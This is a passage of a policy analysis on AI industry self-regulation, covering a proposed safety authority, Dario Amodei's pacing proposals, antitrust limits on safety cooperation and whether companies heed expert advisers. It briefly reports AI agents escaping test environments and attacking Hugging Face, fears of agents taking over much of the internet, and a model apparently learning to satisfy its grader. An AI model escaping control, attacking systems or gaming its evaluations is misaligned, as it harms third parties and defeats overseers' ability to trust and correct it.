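These powers depend on one another. Suppose FINRA fines a broker $1 million for misleading its clients. The broker can appeal, but if it loses and still refuses to pay, FINRA can expel it, which ends its right to deal with the public. The fine works because losing that right would cost the broker more. The SEC also protects the broker, because competitors fund FINRA and might otherwise use its rules to drive out a rival.

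| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The authority as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, if they deal with the public | Not at first; later, to offer a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| What happens to a firm that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Later, it could not release the model in the US | No penalty announced |
| Which agency supervises? | The SEC | Not specified, though Washington would back the body | None |

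As reported in September, the authority has none of FINRA's three sources of enforcement power. If it told a developer that a model had failed, the developer could release the model anyway or leave the authority.

The authority might still have some influence. Large customers and insurers could insist on its certificate, and a company that resigned just after failing a test would look bad. Hassabis expected firms to want the status that comes with being tested. Members could also sign contracts that let the authority fine them, if competition law allows it. These pressures work best on firms that care about their reputations, and a developer that has decided to cut corners can ignore most of them.

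### Where the plan stands in December 2026

As of early December, none of the companies behind the authority appears to have announced it, and neither they nor an established news outlet has confirmed claims that it formally launched in October. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a 2 December Axios article, lists the White House accord among the results of the autumn's debate but does not mention the authority.

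The accord covers some of the same ground. Its signatories promised internal controls, teams to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to act on the auditors' reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism either. Auditors are due by 31 December, so the companies will probably choose the first ones before the authority can certify any.

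The UK AI Security Institute has also started work on technical best practice for frontier developers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says that it does not seek to impose requirements, but that its advice could later inform formal standards. This approach involves a public body early in the drafting, which the American plan currently does not do.

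### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants common standards to also limit how fast companies improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so their abilities could improve faster than the methods for controlling them. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which he thinks showed what a badly aligned group of agents will do. The attack caused little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

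He proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators from outside the company ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

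Amodei argues that AI companies could now make good use of a slowdown. He accepts that they might have wasted one in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. This is a serious argument, though his estimate of what researchers could achieve in that time is a judgement.

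By 30 November, Amodei was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five parts: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

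Anthropic has adopted weaker versions of some of these itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model for research into more capable ones. It also moved more than 100 people from work on capabilities to safety and security. If Anthropic's account is right, it gave something up to make these changes. But 14 days is far short of 60, and the gap illustrates Amodei's point that there is a limit to what one company can do while its rivals keep advancing.

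Critics doubt that Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a limit that holds every developer in place would suit it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's standards remain far too low and that by competing so hard it pushes others to go faster. Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the field, but he believes a leader can also pull its rivals towards safer habits.

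### Each company responsible for its own products

Zuckerberg rejects coordination on safety standards. He thinks individual companies should make sure their own products are safe, and that no public or private body should govern AI as a whole, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang similarly regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve.

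The objections to common standards are not only self-interested. When one company makes all the decisions about a product, courts and customers know whom to blame, but a careless company can use a certificate from a shared body to deflect blame. And if a common standard is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. The 2025 exercise lends this some support, because Anthropic and OpenAI had developed quite different tests and each learned from the other's. If both had been following one official list, they might have had the same blind spots.

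The people a company harms may not be its customers, which weakens the case for relying on individual responsibility. Hugging Face, for example, had not bought the agents that attacked it. A lawsuit can compensate a victim afterwards, but only up to what the company can pay. If a company worth $200 billion caused $500 billion of damage, other people would bear at least $300 billion of it, and the company's owners would have had too little reason to prevent it. Individual responsibility probably works well enough for ordinary faults, but much less well for the disasters Amodei has in mind.

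### Who would write the rules?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he objects that the companies with the most to gain would write the rules and decide who takes part. He does not oppose rules in themselves.

Certification costs could fall unevenly. If certifying a model cost $5 million, a company that sells one model worldwide would hardly notice, but a firm that adapts 40 small models for 40 customers would owe $200 million. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes this argument against Amodei's plan, which he calls "regulatory capture".

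Developers of open models also worry that a standard could seem neutral but be impossible for them to meet. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, so it could not meet a standard that required every developer to do either.

Hassabis's version partly addresses this through its exemptions and its seats for open-source representatives. The September plan is less reassuring. Meta and many open-model developers would probably escape the first round of assessments, but if their models became capable enough, they could later have to follow standards that their competitors had written without them. Exempting all open models would also be a poor solution, since anyone can use them without safeguards. It would be fairer to define a frontier model by tested ability, publish the threshold, and give open developers a vote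 before the first standards take effect.

### The case for a public regulator

Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and many others agree. A public regulator can bind companies that refuse to join voluntary schemes, and it answers to voters through their government. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries that cannot wait for the US government to act. India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and others would admit companies to their combined markets only if the companies' models had passed compulsory tests and independent audits. This would add the penalty for staying out that is the main thing missing from the industry's plan, if the countries all kept to the rule even when it excluded a popular product.

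InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators. Senators from both parties were also preparing a bill to let the commerce secretary test models before release. By early December, Congress had passed no such law.

Defenders of self-regulation reply that companies can start at once. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that rivals have a selfish reason to police one another because they share a reputation. A government regulator could also act too hastily or do too little, depending on who is president. The government that would appoint the regulator abruptly forced Fable 5 off the market in June, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax.

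A law can limit that danger by specifying when the regulator may act, but those limits can also make the law useless. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model. Requiring a judge's approval seems a sensible protection against another hurried shutdown. Requiring an imminent risk is harder to defend, because testing a model before release is meant to find dangers while there is still time to fix them.

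## Does competition law allow developers to cooperate on safety?

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what rivals may agree on, even when their intentions are good. AI developers are fairly free to warn each other about flaws, but the law gets stricter the closer an agreement comes to deciding what they sell and when. The standards body and joint slowdown that some developers want therefore carry more legal risk than the warnings they already exchange.

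### The law in the United States and Europe

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. If rivals agree to fix prices, divide customers among themselves or limit output, the courts condemn the agreement without examining its effects. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition, whether it also brings benefits such as a better product, and whether the companies could have got those benefits in a less restrictive way. Two bakeries that agree to charge $5 a loaf break the law even if $5 is a fair price. If they instead set up a joint laboratory to check flour for contamination, a court would weigh the effects and probably approve.

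Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not break it. But an agreement need not be written, and courts can infer one from what companies do. The Justice Department can prosecute clear cases, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Customers can also sue, and those who win receive three times their losses.

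Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". It exempts agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. A senior EU official said in March 2026 that the Commission can pursue collusion through pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement, because concerted practices or an exchange of information are enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

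### Sharing a security flaw

In the earlier invented example, Alder sent its rival Birch a description of a jailbreak and some test prompts. Of the agreements developers are considering, this kind is the safest under competition law. Birch still decides alone whether and how to fix its chatbot and when to launch the next one, and customers of both companies get safer products.

The same message could become unlawful if Alder added its launch date, planned prices or training budget, because Birch could then compete less hard. An agreement that neither company would advertise its better resistance to jailbreaks would also be unlawful. Sending the message through a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum does not remove the risk. In July 2026 a US appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates through shared software, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition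 Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) explains. The casinos allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software current, nonpublic data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels the year before, so the boundary is still uncertain, but both cases concerned prices rather than security.

The best US precedent is a 2014 joint policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covers technical material, such as the traces an attack leaves and ways to defend against it, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. Most jailbreak reports fit that description, but a warning about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model fits less well because it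 also reveals something about a future product.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. A trick that makes a chatbot help someone break into a network might count as a threat indicator, but one that makes it explain how to grow a biological virus is harder to classify as a cybersecurity matter. The Act is temporary. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November for less than three months, so companies that rely on it must keep checking whether it is still in force. The 2014 statement has no expiry date, but it only describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law.

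### A common test before release

Suppose six developers agree that none of them will release a model until it passes a common test for biological risk. US courts usually judge industry standards under the rule of reason, because standards can make products safer and easier to compare. Much would depend on the test's design. The agreement would be easier to defend if the test measured a real danger, if developers outside the group could take it for a reasonable fee, and if a developer that failed could see the reasons and appeal.

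Companies have misused standards before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. The company and its allies had packed a standards meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Developers of closed models could do something similar by voting for a requirement that no open model can meet.

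Two practical details could also raise competition concerns. If members can see who has booked the 30-day test, they learn one another's launch dates, so people who do not work for any member would have to run it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out computing power that smaller developers need. If the three companies agreed to refuse any model without a certificate, a court might treat the refusal as a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn outright.

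Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the main difficulty is that the six developers' agreement makes their test compulsory. A standard normally raises no concern if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. The test fails the last condition, so the developers would need to show either that it does not harm competition or that it qualifies for the exemption in Article 101. Making the test voluntary would meet that condition, but a test that developers can ignore would do little to stop a dangerous release.

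### An agreement to wait

Now suppose that Alder and Birch each plan to release a better model on 1 March and agree to wait until 1 September. This resembles an agreement between oil producers to pump less. Customers get less than competition would have given them, and neither company has to worry about losing customers to the other during the delay. If 10 million subscribers would each have gained $3 a month from the better models, they lose $180 million over the six months, and a court could award them three times that, $540 million.

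The comparison with oil is imperfect because the companies can sell as many subscriptions as before and may use some of the delay to make the models safer. A court might therefore apply the rule of reason instead of condemning the agreement outright. Even then, the companies would struggle to argue that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could change that policy.

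In the closest European case, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total in 2021 because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The case shows that rivals can break competition law by restraining technical progress, even if they don't fix prices. Because the carmakers' agreement left the air dirtier, the case doesn't establish that the Commission would punish a delay that made AI safer.

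A joint delay might qualify for the European exemption if the companies could prove that it was necessary. They would argue that a developer that slows down alone loses customers to a less careful rival. The Commission could reply that Anthropic has already delayed training by at least six weeks on its own. The companies would also have to show that consumers benefit, but many of the people a safer model protects are not customers. Under the 2023 guidelines, companies can count benefits to wider society if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the product's consumers. That might help the developers, since so many people use AI.

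A short delay for a specific repair is much easier to defend. If Alder found a flaw in software that both companies use, the two could agree to keep it secret until both had fixed it. This would protect their customers without holding back either company's next model.

### Amodei's request and the replies

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government need not join talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This phrase does not specify which kinds. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes the waiver request as seeking permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, the riskiest of the subjects above. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

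OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than these statements suggest, because Lehane was talking about conversations on safety, while Amodei also wants rivals to agree on how fast to go.

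Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the two together would protect established companies from newcomers, though he said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier, he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as a sign of health, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Someone who thinks frequent releases benefit the public would probably consider an agreement to slow them harmful.

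The Justice Department was more open to helping. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

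By early October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Some in Congress had taken up the idea before Amodei's essay. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the draft annual defence bill, but it would not protect the companies unless the bill became law (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

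### What a waiver could and could not do

An agency cannot waive the Sherman Act, but it can promise not to sue. It can do this in general guidance or in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Judges may find such statements persuasive, but customers and state governments can still sue, and only Congress can take away that right.

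On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) on behalf of paying customers across the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three publicly endorsed it. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to each company deciding separately to do so.

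The case looks weak based on what is publicly known. Four executives can praise an idea without agreeing to act on it, and their public statements set no common date or limit. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. A federal judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, because the consumers who sued had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may find it just as hard to prove which models they would have had by now. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, and it gives company lawyers a reason to keep future talks vague or avoid them.

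### Obstacle or excuse?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". For ordinary safety work, good evidence supports their suspicion. The Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models that summer, all without a waiver. If fear of the law had been holding back further work of this kind, a developer would probably have asked for a meeting or a business review letter before asking for an exemption. Competition law also does not stop the Forum from publishing how many warnings its members exchange in a year.

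The uncertainty is real, though. The Forum's members needed about a year to negotiate their agreement, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly limited even the warnings they share about Chinese copying because they are unsure what the law allows. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the antitrust division, would not comment on that exchange but said his team monitored collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In December 2024 the agencies had also withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, the best-known official guide to the subject. Updated guidance with worked examples would solve most of this problem without exempting anyone from the law.

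A joint slowdown is different because competition law is an obstacle to it. Whether the law should prevent one is a political question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also argues that a slowdown would favour incumbents, and an exemption would permit one without any public decision on how long the delay should last or what it should achieve. But if Amodei is right that a group of AI agents could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, using older chatbots for a few more months would be a minor inconvenience by comparison.

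The companies could avoid most of the problem by asking the government to impose the delay. US law protects rivals who lobby together for regulation, and even the subscribers who are suing do not object to it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A developer that waits because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to set the pace.

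If Congress does not act, the Defense Production Act may still give developers a way to cooperate. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would go well beyond that, and an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax seems unlikely to try.

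## Do companies follow the advice of the experts they appoint?

Competition law hardly restricts a developer that seeks advice from doctors or professors, but the developer is usually just as free to ignore that advice. How easily it can do so depends on which of four arrangements it has chosen.

| Arrangement | How the experts get information | What they can do if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists who improve one feature | The company gives them particular questions or answers to review | Complain or stop work |
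| A standing advisory council | Staff brief it at meetings | Object, resign or, if their contracts allow, go public |
| A safety committee of the board | Management briefs it, and it can ask for more | Delay or stop a release |
| Outside trustees who elect directors | The company notifies them of major decisions | Choose different directors |

Experts lower in the table have more formal power, but they usually know less about the details of the product. A psychiatrist who reads 50 of a chatbot's answers may spot a fault that no trustee would hear about.

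### What the clinicians changed

In 2025 The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. That October, OpenAI announced that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors had helped it improve the chatbot's answers to people in distress.

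According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers in three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed its definitions. Clinicians also wrote ideal answers and rated answers from different models. OpenAI trained its default model to follow the guides and released the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

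OpenAI's main claim was that ChatGPT now gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the guides than the version of GPT-5 released in August. The company made this estimate itself, mostly from real conversations. Clinicians graded a separate set of more than 1,800 answers to difficult prompts and found a smaller improvement when they compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated test on difficult conversations showed the largest gains.

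| | Automated pass rate, previous GPT-5 to new | Fall in failures on that test | Fall in poor answers found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

The last two columns use different questions and different older models, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap between them is what one would expect if the model had partly learned to satisfy the grader. The automated test applied OpenAI's own guides, which had also shaped the training, while the clinicians could use their own judgement. The clinicians' figures are therefore the better evidence. They are encouraging, but the new model still gave about 61 poor answers about psychosis or mania for every 100 that GPT-4o gave.

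The clinicians' grades have weaknesses too. Some of the graders may have been judging a model trained on answers they had written themselves, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether they knew which model had produced each answer. Two clinicians agreed on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. Better answers are a change in conduct, but nobody has shown that fewer users came to harm, which would matter a great deal given how many people use the product. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

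Later evidence mostly suggests that the new model improved, but only partly. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) reports that an MIT laboratory found the model significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The laboratory had worked with OpenAI before, so it was not fully independent.

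In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, but it later found more to fix. Seven months after that estimate, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by a further 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two tests were probably different, which is a reason not to treat either score as a measure of how ChatGPT behaves in general. OpenAI also did not give a starting point for the 50% improvement, which could be a rise from 40% to 60%, for example, or from 60% to 90%.

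The 2026 work is a good example of how to use specialists. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep short notes when a user showed signs of danger, so that it could recognise a related request in a later conversation. The company asked clinicians when to write a note, how much of the earlier conversation mattered, and how long the note should stay relevant. A forensic psychologist can answer those questions, and an engineer can build the answers into the product.

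### The council and "adult mode"

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and added that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It announced the eight-member council on 14 October 2025, a month after the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry, as Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* points out. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised the choice of members, although OpenAI's separate network of clinicians includes specialists in suicide prevention.

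Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted some of its members individually about parental controls, asking which ones to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI says they made the messages to parents more caring and respectful.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, and he suggested the feature would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder, which drew on a Wall Street Journal investigation. In its next known advice, in January 2026, the council unanimously opposed the plan. Its members warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly find a way to use the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.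 One of them said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature.

The error rate of OpenAI's age checks supported the warning about children. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the checks mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million users under 18 each week, that could have given 12 million of them access to Adult Mode.

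In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying it had more important work to do. Later that month, after the Journal revealed the advisers' opposition, OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was on hold indefinitely. In September adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI ended up roughly where its advisers wanted, but they may not have been the reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) partly credits them. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the decision to staff, who worried about attachment and children, and to investors, who saw a lot of risk for little profit. If the council's advice had been enough on its own, OpenAI would presumably have stopped in January. The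 advice may still have helped people with more leverage make their case. OpenAI now wants to see research on emotional attachment, a concern close to the council's, before it decides.

Employees who objected may have taken a greater risk than the advisers. TechRadar reports that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy, soon after she raised concerns about adult mode. The company says her departure was unrelated to her objections.

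OpenAI's web page about the council has since gone from listing eight names to listing six. The page doesn't give a reason, so outsiders can't tell whether the two people resigned in protest, no longer had time or left for some other reason.

### Two older failures

Google's council did not last long enough to give any advice. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April. The episode is little evidence of whether Google would have listened, but it shows that a company can damage a council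 through its choice of members, and that the staff who have to act on the advice may refuse to accept the advisers.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, has both followed and gone against the advice of its AI ethics board. In 2019 the board publicly advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Smith paused the project within days of announcing it.

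The resignations, along with a public outcry, probably helped to stop the drones. But most of the board's members had now left, so it could not use the same threat again. Its earlier success on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on Axon's body cameras. A company that accepts advice can reverse its decision later, when the advisers have gone and the technology has improved.

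### A committee that can stop a release

Unlike the well-being council, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release until safety concerns are addressed, a power it shares with the full board. It gained this power in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board and Altman left it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

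Kolter has also given the best evidence that the committee uses its power. He testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when the committee acted or why. Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the delays fixed anything. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) covered OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is also unclear whether the committee played any part in that decision.

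The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and in safety decisions its duty is to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. But when the campaign Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware to have a second such director within a year of its October 2025 restructuring. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had their own staff.

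Staff matter because the committee learns about safety tests from company leaders and may never hear of a warning sign that managers overlook. For instance, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes from test environments that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. A veto over releases would have come too late anyway, because the agents attacked during testing.

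A board can also have the formal power to make a decision but be unable to enforce it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. A committee that asks for two more weeks of testing is in a much stronger position, because few employees will threaten to quit over a short delay.

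### Trustees who choose the directors

Anthropic took a different approach with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors, starting with one of five and rising to a majority as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Trustees choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic, and they receive advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company.

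The first directors the trust elected were Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, but neither was known for work on AI safety. The trustees have never publicly removed a director, and they are not known to have changed any release.

The trust is designed to work slowly. If the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to sell, they cannot block it. They can ask the directors to intervene and, if the directors refuse, replace those whose seats the trust controls, but by then customers may have been using the model for weeks. The threat of replacement should influence directors' habits more than their individual decisions, because it gives them a reason to take safety seriously all year, though outsiders cannot observe this effect.

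Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic did not give the size of that majority when it announced the trust. It defended the rule as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, which is reasonable for an untested structure. But shareholders would be most tempted to use this power when the trustees were costing them a lot of money, which is also when the trustees would be most needed.

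### When companies listen

Timing seems to explain several of these cases. OpenAI consulted experts on parental controls while it was still deciding what to build. But Altman had already publicly promised adult mode, so following the advice in January would have meant an embarrassing retreat. Axon accepted advice on face recognition before it had a product to sell, but later hurried to announce its drones after a massacre.

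It also helps to ask a narrow question. Clinicians could mark an answer as good or bad, and engineers could train a model on the result. One of the council's first topics, "What is well-being?", doesn't lead to any particular change in the software. But a clear answer isn't enough. The council's advice on adult mode was clear, and so was an earlier suggestion that ChatGPT should nudge people to take a break. That suggestion came out of OpenAI and MIT research that included a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the company set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

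Reminders to take a break are easy to program, but they encourage people to use the product less. Adult mode was expected to bring growth, and Axon's drones were a new line of business. The advice that companies took quickly, on the wording of a message or the quality of an answer, cost them little revenue. The effect on revenue may matter more than timing or clarity. It would also explain some of the pattern in both, since a company has little reason to avoid asking early and precise questions about things it is happy to change.

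Publication makes advice harder to ignore. OpenAI carried on with adult mode for two months while the objection was private, then shelved it within weeks of the Journal's report. The timing is consistent with an effect of publication, though investors' doubts and the faulty age checks could have produced the same result. Publication did not bring prompt action in another case. OpenAI and MIT published their findings about heavy users in March 2025, but OpenAI did not introduce break reminders until later.

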